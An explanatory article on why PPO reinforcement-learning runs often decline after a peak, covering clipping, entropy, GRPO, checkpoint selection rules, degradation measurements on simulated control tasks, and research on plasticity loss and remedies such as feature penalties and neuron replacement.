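# Why policy optimization gets worse after its peak, and what picking the best checkpoint selects for

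## What are PPO, checkpoints and a late decline in performance?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which a team at OpenAI published in 2017, is one of its most widely used methods. Engineers have used PPO to train robots, to play strategy games and to fit large language models to human preferences. During training, performance can climb to a peak, fall, and never recover. Developers therefore save copies of the program's neural network during training, called checkpoints, and often keep an earlier copy that scored well instead of the final one.

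Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to move forward quickly without wasting effort. Averaged over 30 runs, its score rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode, although the task and the floor had not changed. A one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker also got substantially worse. Dohare and colleagues ran their experiments for up to 100 million steps. Experiments on these robots typically stop at about 3 million, so a researcher who stopped there could have seen the ant's score rise and missed the collapse. A developer who had saved a copy of the ant's network near the peak would go back to that copy and discard the rest of the run.

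### Policy, return, critic and advantage

In *Walker2D*, a task from Gymnasium, a public library of test environments, the two-legged robot has a torso and six motorized joints. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the program reads 17 numbers that describe the robot's height, joint angles and velocities (the state) and sets six torques (the action). The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the rule is a neural network, which can be small. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced PPO, used two hidden layers of 64 units for robots like this one. The network outputs the center of a bell curve for each torque, and the program draws the actual torque at random from that curve so that the robot tries new actions.

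At each step, the walker earns 1 point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in meters per second, minus a small penalty for effort. The episode ends when the walker falls or after 1,000 steps, which is 8 simulated seconds. The return is the total reward collected in one episode. A walker that moves at 3 meters per second and stays upright for the whole episode earns about 4 points a step, for a return of about 4,000, while one that falls after 50 steps at the same speed gets about 200.

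Returns vary between episodes because the starting position and the actions are both partly random. A policy's performance is therefore its expected return, the average over all the episodes it might produce. Developers usually cannot compute this exactly, so they estimate it from a sample of episodes. A late decline is a lasting fall in expected return after a peak, so one bad episode or a brief dip does not count.

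PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which predicts the return from a given state onward. The advantage of an action is how much better it did than the critic predicted. In practice PPO discounts later rewards, and Schulman and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 per step in their robot experiments. Suppose the critic predicts 300 before a step and 302 after it, and the step earns a reward of 4. The one-step advantage is then 4 + 0.99 × 302 − 300 = 2.98, so the action did slightly better than predicted. The usual estimator also adds the corresponding differences from later steps, with weights that shrink by about 6% per step. If the walker stumbles ten steps later, the stumble counts against the earlier action at a little over half weight.

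### One PPO cycle

PPO repeats a short cycle. With the settings that Schulman and colleagues used for simulated robots, it goes like this:

1. The program runs the current policy for 2,048 steps. It records each state, action and reward, and the probability that the policy gave to the action.
2. It computes an advantage for every recorded action from the rewards and the critic's predictions.
3. It divides the records into batches of 64 and takes one gradient step per batch, which is a small change of the network's weights in the direction that raises the training objective. One pass through the data takes 32 steps, and the program makes ten passes, or 320 steps in all. The critic trains on the same data, to reduce the squared error of its predictions.
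4. It discards the data and collects a fresh batch with the updated policy.

A run of one million time steps goes through this cycle about 490 times. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) calls the data collection the outer loop and the gradient steps the inner loop. Training can go wrong in either loop. Each batch of data comes from the policy that the previous cycle produced, so a policy that has become worse then learns from its own worse behavior. The critic also has to predict the returns of a policy that keeps changing. Researchers call this shifting of data and targets non-stationarity.

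### The clipped objective

Making ten passes over the same data saves a lot of simulation, but the data describe the policy that collected them, and after the first gradient step the policy is already different. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps on the same data, without any restraint, often led to "destructively large policy updates". PPO therefore limits how much the objective can gain from a change in the policy.

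For each recorded action, let r be the probability that the updated policy gives to the action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. If the probability was 0.40 and is now 0.48, r is 1.2. At the start of each cycle r is 1 everywhere. Let A be the advantage. PPO then maximizes the average, over all the records, of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is r held between the two limits. With the common choice ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The table works the formula out for an action that did better than expected (A = +2) and for one that did worse (A = −2).

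| Ratio r | Objective when A = +2 | Objective when A = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | −3.0 |

For the good action, the objective rises as the action becomes more likely, up to r = 1.2, and is flat above that. For the bad action, the objective rises as the action becomes less likely, down to r = 0.8, and is flat below that. The minimum in the formula matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If the bad action has become more likely, say r = 1.5, the formula uses the unclipped value of −3.0, so clipping doesn't reduce the gradient that makes the action less likely again.

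Clipping made a large difference in the original tests. Schulman and colleagues compared several objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same method with no restraint averaged −0.39, largely because it ended up far worse than random on one task.

Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not prevent one. Suppose r for the good action has reached 1.15. The objective still increases with r there, so the next gradient step raises r and might carry it past the limit of 1.2 to 1.5. Once r is past the limit, the gradient from that record is zero, as *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) points out, so that record does not move r back toward 1.2. Because all states share one set of weights, a step that improves the objective on other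 records can push r further out on this one, and it can change the policy in states that are missing from the batch.

PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization, limited policy changes more strictly. It maximized a similar objective but set an explicit limit on the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the old and new policies. Moalla and colleagues call PPO's clipping a heuristic for such a trust region, but clipping can fail to keep policy changes small. In long runs on several simulated robots, *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the policy changed more in each update as performance dropped.

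### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's action probabilities are. For a set of actions with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log p. In a state with two actions, entropy is highest when the policy picks each half the time, at 0.69 (with natural logarithms). It falls to 0.33 at 90% and 10%, and to 0.06 at 99% and 1%. At 99% and 1%, the policy tries the second action about once in a hundred visits, so if that action is better, training will be slow to detect this. For the walker's continuous torques, low entropy means narrow bell curves.

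Developers often add a small entropy bonus to PPO's objective so that the policy keeps exploring. Schulman and colleagues used one for Atari video games but not for the simulated robots. Entropy tends to fall during training unless something offsets the decline. *Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recorded falling entropy in PPO on a range of control tasks. On one of them, a two-legged robot called Bipedal-Walker, performance stalled and then got worse with more training. Falling entropy and worsening performance occurred in the same runs, but that alone does not show that one caused the other.

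### GRPO, the variant for language models

When the policy is a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is a complete answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic. The critic is typically as large as the language model, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute.

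GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers to a math problem are right and earn 1 point, and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Usually, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt about which answers to prefer. The standard form of GRPO also subtracts a penalty when the model moves away from a fixed reference model. This penalty is separate from clipping, which depends only on how much the model has changed since the latest batch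 of answers.

### Checkpoints and the three selection rules

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights at one point in training. Saving one takes few resources and is easy to automate. Stable-Baselines3, a popular reinforcement-learning library, has one tool that saves a copy at a fixed interval, such as every 1,000 steps, and another that periodically tests the policy in a separate environment and saves the best one so far. Developers usually freeze a network's weights before deploying it, so the choice of checkpoint determines which policy people use.

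In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) reviewed several software libraries and found three selection rules, often built in as defaults that users never examine.

The "last" rule keeps the policy that exists when training stops. Stable-Baselines3 does this by default. The rule requires no extra computation, but it picks the best policy only if performance has not declined.

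The "train" rule keeps the policy with the best average return over recent training episodes. Two other libraries, Sample Factory and RL Games, use this rule. It also requires no extra episodes, but the score is imprecise. The recent episodes come from several successive policies, so a policy's score can partly reflect how earlier policies performed. The episodes also include the random variation that training adds for exploration.

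The "validation" rule pauses training at intervals, runs the current policy in episodes that aren't used for learning, and keeps the policy with the best average over its own episodes. Echevarrieta and colleagues used five episodes per test and spaced the tests so that they took about 20% as much computation as the learning itself. In their PPO experiments, this rule found better policies than the other two in most comparisons, and its advantage was largest where performance had fallen most.

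These rules depend on scores, and three quantities are easy to confuse. The training score is the average return in the episodes that the program collects to learn from. The evaluation score is the average return in episodes run only to measure the policy. Performance in use is how well the policy does the job it was built for, under the conditions of that job. For a walking robot, that might mean walking on a real floor instead of a simulated one. For a language model trained on math problems with an automatic checker, the training score is the share of answers that the checker accepts. The evaluation score might come from a fixed set of other problems, and performance in use is whether the answers help the people who ask.

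An evaluation score can be used both to choose a checkpoint and to report how good the chosen one is. Echevarrieta and colleagues selected policies on five starting positions and then estimated each policy's true return on 500 different ones, because a policy that scores best on five episodes may owe part of its lead to luck.

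## How often does performance fall after its peak, and how far?

Small falls in performance are common in PPO training. Lasting collapses depend on the task and the length of training. On seven simulated control tasks, Echevarrieta and colleagues found that the current policy was often somewhat worse than the best earlier policy in the same run, but usually not much worse. In much longer runs, PPO has collapsed on some tasks and not on others. These results can't be combined into a single rate because the experiments differ in length, settings and tasks.

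### Four patterns in a learning curve

A learning curve plots a policy's score against training time. If a walking robot scores 4,000 in one test and 3,000 in a later one, the drop could come from evaluation noise, a plateau, an oscillation or a lasting collapse.

If a drop in score is only evaluation noise, the policy is no worse than before, and the second test happened to include more bad episodes. Suppose single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 1,000. If each test averages five episodes, the difference between two tests has a standard error of about 630, so a gap of 1,000 could easily be chance. With 500 episodes per test, the standard error is about 63, and the same gap is almost certainly real. A developer can check for noise by loading both checkpoints and running each for several hundred episodes, ideally from the same starting positions.

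Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how accurately small tests rank policies. They ranked the policies in each run by their average return from 500 starting states, then again using a separate, smaller set. With five starting states, the average correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order) ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the task. With 50, it was at least 0.95 on every task.

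A plateau, where performance stops rising but does not fall, can look like a decline because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one and later scores fall short of it. In that case, the apparent peak scores no better than later checkpoints when it is tested again on fresh episodes. Beukman and colleagues traced some of PPO's plateaus to noisy estimates of the training objective. When they ran more than a million copies of the environment in parallel, performance kept rising for up to one trillion steps, so a long run does not have to end in a plateau or a decline.

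In an oscillation, true performance falls and then recovers, perhaps many times. To distinguish this from a lasting collapse, the developer has to continue the same run, without going back to an earlier checkpoint, and see whether the policy regains its old level. Even then, a collapse is only known to last until the end of the run. Dohare and colleagues kept training their collapsed ant until 50 million steps, which gave it more than ten times as long to recover as it had taken to reach its peak. Moalla and colleagues found that the policy typically stops changing after a collapse, which provides another sign that one has occurred.

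Looking at individual runs also helps. If three of ten runs collapse from 4,000 to zero and the rest stay at 4,000, the mean falls to 2,800, which looks like a moderate decline in every run. The median stays at 4,000, which looks like a plateau. Runs that oscillate at different times can average out to a flat line.

Some runs get worse without reaching a peak. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes PPO training of language models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, typically fell from the start of training, and their answers became much shorter. The best checkpoint in such a run is the one from before training, so this is an early failure rather than a late decline, and it may have different causes.

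### A measure of degradation

To measure how far policies fall, Echevarrieta and colleagues trained PPO on seven tasks, with 30 runs per task. Each run had its own random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the later random choices. From the 500-state scores, they define degradation at any moment in a run as

(best − current) / (best − min(current, average))

Here "best" is the highest return of any policy so far in the run, "current" is the latest policy's return, and "average" is the mean return of all policies so far. The value is 0 when the latest policy is the best yet and 1 when its return has fallen to the average or below.

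Suppose the best policy so far returns 3,000, the current one returns 2,000, and the average is 1,500. Degradation is 1,000 / 1,500, or 0.67, so the current policy has lost two-thirds of the best policy's lead over the average. Degradation is capped at 1, so a policy below the average gets the same value whether it returns 1,200 or zero.

The degradation value depends heavily on the average return so far, so it differs from the percentage of performance lost. If the best return is 3,000 and the current return is 2,900, the loss is about 3%. Degradation is 0.07 if the average is 1,500, but 0.5 if the run has been on a high plateau and the average is 2,800. Tiny absolute losses can also give high values early in training, when all policies are poor. With a best return of 60, an average of 50 and a current return of 45, degradation is 1.

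Degradation is also measured at a single point in training, so a policy that is about to recover can show the same degradation as one at the start of a permanent collapse.

### Results on seven control tasks

The tasks range from landing a small spacecraft (LunarLander) to making simulated robots swim, hop, run or walk. The table gives the size of each task, its median degradation, and the point where performance leveled off, averaged over the 30 runs.

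| Task | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the action | Median degradation | Leveling off begins (% of run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | 0.02 | 85 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 4 | 0.10 | 71 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 0.12 | 70 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.23 | 31 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 0.30 | 80 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.32 | 68 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 0.44 | 77 |

In LunarLander, the current policy was typically almost as good as the best one so far. In Walker2d, it had typically lost 44% of the best policy's lead over the average. Echevarrieta and colleagues note that degradation tends to be greater in more complex tasks. The first two tasks use a simple two-dimensional physics engine, and the other five use MuJoCo, a more detailed simulator. But there are only seven tasks, and size alone does not explain their order. Ant is the largest task but has a lower median than Walker2d, and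 the medians of HalfCheetah and Walker2d differ by 0.12 although the tasks are the same size.

The researchers used a library's tuned settings for each task, but they switched off the rescaling of state readings, which those settings include for some tasks. Leaving it on might increase or reduce the degradation.

These medians cover the whole run, so they include early drops as well as late decline. Echevarrieta and colleagues divide each run into an initialization phase, before the policy improves consistently, a learning phase, and a convergence phase, after performance levels off. Degradation was often worst during initialization, with values close to 1 for BipedalWalker, Ant and Walker2d. The policy is still close to random at that stage, so a drop below its best score so far is not a decline from a trained peak.

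The convergence phase is more informative about late decline. The researchers define it as beginning once the return is close to the best that the run will reach from that point on. In a run that peaks and then collapses, the phase would normally start at or before the peak, so it would include the fall. They chart the degradation in this phase but don't list its medians, though two of their other results give a rough idea of it.

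Median degradation was below 0.5 in 18 of the 21 combinations of seven tasks and three phases. The three exceptions are probably the initialization phases of BipedalWalker, Ant and Walker2d. If so, median degradation in the convergence phase was below 0.5 for every task.

The second result compares the current policy's return with both the best and the worst in the run. In the convergence phase of all seven tasks, the median policy was at least 75% of the way from the worst return to the best. If the worst was 0 and the best 4,000, for example, it would score at least 3,000. Severe collapse was therefore not typical in these runs, but because these are medians, a minority of the 30 runs could have collapsed without affecting them much.

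### Longer runs and other reasons why estimates differ

Other researchers trained PPO for longer and found more severe declines. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* reports 30 runs per task on MuJoCo robots, using Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. On several tasks, average performance dropped gradually as training went on. Thirty runs per task is good evidence that the decline is real on the tasks in the paper's figure, but the figure leaves out tasks where PPO did not collapse, so it doesn't show what share of tasks are affected.

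Whether researchers see a collapse depends partly on how long they train. Moalla and colleagues saw collapse in three of six Atari games and three of four MuJoCo tasks, but they made more passes over each batch of data than usual so that collapse would come sooner. With the usual number of passes, PPO still collapsed on the Atari game Phoenix in runs of 200 million steps, twice as long as their main Atari experiments. A short benchmark would miss this collapse and the ant's. However, a collapse at 20 million steps may not matter to a developer who needs only 3 million, so the most useful estimate comes from runs as long as the developer's own.

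Learning-rate decay complicates comparisons between short and long runs. The learning rate sets the size of each gradient step, and many developers lower it steadily to zero over the run. The last updates are then too small to change the policy much, so training may end before a decline can develop. In a run of 3 million steps with this schedule, the rate reaches zero at 3 million. In a run of 30 million, it is still at 90% of its starting value at that point. The longer run therefore makes many more large updates and can't be treated as the shorter run with extra training added at the end.

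Learning rate decay does not reliably prevent a decline. The runs in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* used it, and performance still dropped on several tasks. Moalla and colleagues kept the learning rate constant. Neither team compared decay with a constant rate on the same tasks, so we can't tell from their results how many collapses decay prevents or delays.

The choice of tasks can make collapse look more common than it is, because researchers who propose a remedy have a reason to pick tasks where the usual method fails. *Manifold Percolation* (2025), for instance, compares PPO with a modified version on HalfCheetah. Standard PPO does well early on and then drops sharply after about 180 rounds of training, while the modified version stays high. HalfCheetah is also one of the seven tasks in the degradation study. There, the median policy in the convergence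 phase kept at least 75% of the range between worst and best, so PPO usually did not collapse on HalfCheetah with that study's settings.

The way results are plotted can instead hide declines. Many learning curves plot the training score. When Echevarrieta and colleagues compared such curves with the policies' true returns, the training curves were generally smoother and often kept rising when true performance did not. Some drops appeared later or smaller in the training curves than they really were.

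Smoothing a curve with a moving average can also hide a short peak. If five successive policies have returns of 2,000, 2,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 2,000, their average is 2,400, and the plot gives little sign that one policy was twice as good as the others. A developer who relies on the smoothed curve might keep the last policy without noticing the better one.

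## Does the network lose its ability to learn?

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new targets, and plasticity loss is the decline of that ability during training. PPO needs plasticity even when the task never changes, because its training data and targets keep shifting with the policy. Researchers have measured a severe loss of plasticity in several PPO collapses.

But plasticity loss more easily explains why a policy fails to recover than why it gets worse. A network that can't learn anything new could still keep a good policy, so plasticity loss by itself would only produce a plateau, and something else has to make the policy worse. Dohare and colleagues draw this distinction for their simulated ant, which forgot a good way of walking and then could not relearn one.

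### How researchers measure plasticity

The most direct test is to give the network something new to learn. Moalla and colleagues ran a network with random weights in the environment, recorded its outputs, and trained a copy of a checkpoint to reproduce them in a fixed number of gradient steps. The remaining error is the capacity loss. If an early checkpoint finishes with an error of 0.1 and a later one with 0.5, the network has become worse at learning.

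Three other measures describe the network's last hidden layer, whose outputs are called features. The final layer computes the action probabilities from the features alone, so two states with the same features get the same probabilities.

- **Dead neurons.** A ReLU neuron, the most common kind, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It is dead if it outputs zero for every state in the batch. No gradient passes through a dead neuron, so gradient steps on that batch don't change its incoming weights, and it tends to stay dead.
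- **Pre-activation norm.** This is the overall size of the inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons, before the ReLU or other function is applied. Moalla and colleagues tracked it because the features themselves can look stable while neurons die and the inputs grow enormously.
- **Feature rank.** This is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary from state to state. Moalla and colleagues count how many directions they need to recover 99% of the variation. Suppose the four strongest directions account for 90%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5% of it. The first two recover 98% and the first three recover 99.5%, so the rank is 3.

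A low rank is not always a problem, because a network that treats similar states alike has a lower rank and may generalize better. Moalla and colleagues say it is hard to distinguish this useful simplification from confusing states the network needs to tell apart. In their Atari results, problems seemed to start at single-digit ranks, in a layer of 512 neurons.

### Falling rank and collapse in PPO

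Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games for 100 million frames and on four MuJoCo robots for 5 million. They trained each robot separately with ReLU and tanh neurons, which makes eight MuJoCo settings. They ran each configuration with five random seeds.

The pre-activation norm grew in every game and every robot task. The policy's feature rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight MuJoCo settings. Performance collapsed in only three of the games, so in at least two games the rank declined without a collapse before the run ended.

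Moalla and colleagues also varied the number of passes over each batch, using 4, 6 or 8 on Atari and 10, 15 or 20 on MuJoCo, where the lowest number in each set is the usual setting. More passes made the norm grow faster and the rank fall sooner. In some cases the rank then collapsed at the same time as performance. They interpret extra passes as increasing non-stationarity, because the network fits each batch more closely before the data change. However, eight passes also take twice as many gradient steps as four, so part of the effect could come from more training. They also varied the clip limit ε, but raising it did not consistently speed up or slow down collapse.

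The critic does not seem to have started these collapses. In most of the games and tasks, its feature rank deteriorated only after the policy's performance had dropped and rewards had become rarer. But in Gravitar, a game with very sparse rewards, the critic's rank collapsed first.

Capacity loss rose in both networks during training, and it rose sharply in the policy around the time of the rank collapse. PPO's gain on its own objective per batch also shrank toward zero. These results explain why the policy did not recover. It still received data and gradient steps, but they no longer produced much improvement.

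### High entropy without any response to the state

Low entropy can stop a policy from improving, but the collapsed Atari policies had high entropy and gave nearly the same action probabilities in every state.

This follows from the dead neurons. The final layer multiplies the features by weights and adds a constant bias for each action. If every feature is zero, only the biases remain. Suppose a game has three actions with biases of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The policy then chooses them with probabilities of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, whatever is on the screen. The entropy is 1.095, close to the maximum of 1.099 for three actions, but the policy can't dodge an enemy because its actions don't depend on where the enemy is.

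A developer who tracks only average entropy could mistake this for healthy exploration. Moalla and colleagues detected it by measuring how much the action probabilities varied between states, and found that the variation had fallen to zero. On the robots, where actions are continuous, this measure could drop or rise sharply.

### How shared features defeat clipping

Clipping does not prevent large policy changes, because a gradient step for one state can also change the policy in other states. Moalla and colleagues use a two-state example to show how rank collapse makes this worse.

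Call the states x and y. In both of them the policy took action 1, and the action did better than expected, so PPO should make it more likely in both. All but one of the neurons in the last hidden layer are dead. The remaining feature is 1 in state x and 3 in state y. There are two actions, and the probability of action 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−d × feature))

where d is the difference between the two actions' weights. At the start d is 0, so the probability is 0.50 in both states. With a clip limit of ε = 0.1, it should stop rising at 0.55.

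Gradient steps alternate between the two states, and each one increases d. The table follows the probabilities, assuming small steps.

| Point in the cycle | Value of d | Probability in x | Ratio r in x | Probability in y | Ratio r in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| y reaches its limit | 0.067 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| x reaches its limit | 0.201 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 1.29 |

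Once the probability in state y reaches 0.55, y's own gradient is zero. State x is still below its limit, so the steps for x keep increasing d, which also raises the probability in y. By the time x reaches its limit, the probability in y has risen by 29% instead of 10%.

If the feature were 1 in x and −1 in y, raising the action's probability in x from 0.50 to 0.55 would lower it in y to 0.45, even though the action was good there too.

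In a healthy network, x and y would activate largely different features. A gradient step for x changes the final layer's weights in proportion to x's features, so its effect on y depends on how much the two sets of features overlap. If they don't overlap, the step doesn't change y's probabilities. As the rank falls, the features of different states overlap more, and each step affects more of the other states.

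The example has only two states and keeps the features fixed, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how often it operates in practice. In the Atari runs, the probability ratios that had passed the lower clip limit were far below it around the time of collapse, which is some evidence that the mechanism does operate in practice. When the rank was still high, Moalla and colleagues found no significant relation between the quality of the features and how far the ratios fell below the limit, so they limit their causal claim mainly to the period around the collapse. The mechanism can explain how a network with poor features gets worse quickly, but not why the features deteriorated.

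### Penalizing changes in the features

If deteriorating features contribute to the collapse, then protecting them should prevent it. Moalla and colleagues tested this with an added penalty that they call Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO). For each state s in the batch, let h(s) be the vector of pre-activations in the last hidden layer, and let h_old(s) be the same vector in the policy that collected the data. PFO adds the average of

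‖h(s) − h_old(s)‖²

to the training loss, multiplied by a coefficient. The penalty applies to the pre-activations because a dead neuron would block any gradient from a penalty on its output. The researchers did not tune the coefficient. They chose the power of ten that made the penalty about as large as PPO's own objective.

They tested PFO where the collapse had been worst, with 15 runs per game (five seeds for each of three numbers of passes). On two games, Phoenix and NameThisGame, no run collapsed. The pre-activation norm, the number of dead neurons and the capacity loss fell, and the feature rank rose. Probability ratios also stayed closer to the clip limits. The best runs scored slightly higher than those without PFO. PFO also lessened the collapse in the 200-million-step runs on Phoenix with the usual four passes.

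The PFO results are the strongest evidence from these experiments that the features matter, but they don't isolate the features as the cause. If the pre-activations of the last hidden layer barely change, the action probabilities can change only through the final layer. PFO therefore also limits how much each update changes the policy, and smaller policy changes might have prevented the collapse on their own.

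In a second intervention, Moalla and colleagues made the policy and the critic, which were normally separate networks in these experiments, share all layers except the last. The effect depended on the rewards. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, sharing raised the returns of the worst runs. On Gravitar, where rewards are sparse, the shared features and performance both collapsed. When they randomly hid 90% of the rewards on Phoenix, sharing became harmful there too. This fits the idea that sparse rewards damage the critic's features and that the damage spreads to the policy through the shared layers. Changes to the Adam optimizer also improved the features on Atari but were not enough to prevent collapse.

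### Replacing unused neurons

Dohare and colleagues tried to restore plasticity directly. Their method, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but replaces a few little-used neurons along the way. It gives each neuron a utility score, which is a running average of

|output| × (sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights)

A neuron with a typical output of 0.01 and outgoing weights that add up to 2 scores 0.02, while one with an output of 1 and the same weights scores 2. The method replaces the lowest-scoring neuron. It draws new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new neuron doesn't affect the policy until training changes its outgoing weights. Because a new neuron starts with a score of zero, the method protects it from replacement for a set number of updates (10,000 in the robot experiments).

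The replacement rate there was 0.0001 per update. For a layer of 256 neurons, that amounts to one new neuron about every 39 updates.

In one experiment, the researchers changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor every 2 million steps, so it had to adapt its walk. Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. PPO with continual backpropagation and a mild penalty on large weights (L2 regularization) lost little or none of its ability to learn.

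The experiment with constant friction is more relevant to late decline, because the task never changed. As standard PPO's performance collapsed, most of the network's neurons became dormant, its feature rank dropped sharply and its weights kept growing. With continual backpropagation and the mild weight penalty, performance was still improving when the run ended at 50 million steps. This combination also prevented the decline on the hopper and the walker.

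The weight penalty does not explain this result. By itself, it prevented the ant's decline only at ten times the strength, which made the weights so small that the ant's walk stayed mediocre. With weaker penalties, performance still dropped a lot. So at the mild setting, replacing neurons seems to have prevented the decline. Unlike PFO, replacing neurons doesn't hold the policy close to its previous version, so the two experiments together make a stronger case for plasticity than either would alone.

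Continual backpropagation might stop the policy from getting worse, or it might let the policy recover from each small setback so quickly that the average curve never falls. The published curves are averages over 30 runs and don't show which happens. Performance was also sensitive to the replacement rate, and the ant's performance still declined in a preliminary test of ReDo, a similar method that uses a different score to choose which neurons to replace.

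### Which symptom matters most?

Dead neurons, growing weights and falling rank tend to appear together, so it is hard to tell which of them reduces plasticity. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared them across many remedies. They used PPO to train an agent to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in small mazes. After each round of training, they replaced the 100 mazes with 100 new ones from the same generator. A network that kept its weights did worse on the new mazes than one that restarted from random weights.

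Larger weights and more dead neurons were both correlated with worse performance. When Juliani and Ash put all their measures into one regression, weight size still predicted performance on the training mazes, but the number of dead neurons no longer did. On new test mazes, only the number of dead neurons still predicted performance. These results are correlations at the end of training. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links such symptoms to another factor, a shrinking spread in the policy's actions.

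One remedy changes the activation function so that every neuron always passes on some gradient. It helped when the mazes were new but failed when the researchers instead shuffled the input pixels between rounds, so dead neurons can't be the whole problem. Resetting only the final layer failed in every condition, while penalties that kept the weights small, or close to their initial values, always worked at least partly.

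Layer normalization, which rescales the activations within each layer, fixed the problem on the training mazes but had inconsistent effects on new ones. Dohare and colleagues found that a different kind of normalization made plasticity loss worse in a long series of image tasks.

### Do larger networks have the same problem?

The networks in these experiments were small. Moalla and colleagues used two layers of 64 neurons for the robots, and three convolutional layers followed by one layer of 512 neurons for Atari. Neither network had normalization layers or weight decay, which are both common in larger models. The team says its results may not carry over to other designs.

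In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) compared plain networks with a newer design that has layer normalization and shortcut connections between layers. They trained both with PPO to control three simulated legged robots. The newer design had a higher feature rank on all three, by about 17 to 24 dimensions, but earned comparable returns, so a higher rank did not by itself mean a better policy. Tommaselli and colleagues could also still cause a collapse on purpose by raising the number of passes per batch from 5 to 10.

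Much longer training produced a decline again. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) used PPO in Kinetix, a large collection of generated physics puzzles, with a method that keeps choosing new puzzles according to the agent's progress. When they extended training in the simplest version from 2 billion to 5 billion steps, returns fell, the weights kept growing and the feature rank deteriorated. When they capped the size of the critic's weights and changed how the critic learns, returns kept rising.

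Even so, a higher rank did not always go with a higher return. In the two simpler versions of Kinetix, the improved agent got a higher return than the original but ended with a lower rank. Obando-Ceron and colleagues say their results do not establish that growing weights or falling rank caused the decline. The choice of puzzles also depends on the agent, so the training data shift more than they would on a single fixed task.

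Rank is therefore more useful as a warning sign within one run, where a steep fall to a very low value deserves attention, than for comparing different networks. A moderate difference in rank between two designs may mean nothing.

### Evidence from language models

Language models are far larger, and the evidence on them is less direct. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters to predict text, without reinforcement learning. The models used layer normalization, as modern language models do. Training cycled through eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy and continued training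 the original.

At first, the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after each cycle, because practice on other languages helped. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The two smallest began to slow right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The slowdown was so small that differences between the preceding languages often hid it. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages from the start, so the loss does not require abrupt changes of language.

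From these results, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated when the loss begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. Doubling the model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula puts the onset at 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and at about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Both model sizes are far outside the range the team tested, so these figures are rough guesses.

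Growing weights and dormant neurons, the familiar symptoms of plasticity loss, were unreliable signs of it in these models. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles while plasticity was getting worse. The 12-million-parameter model had the most severe loss of plasticity of the three models examined in detail, but its share of dormant neurons stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

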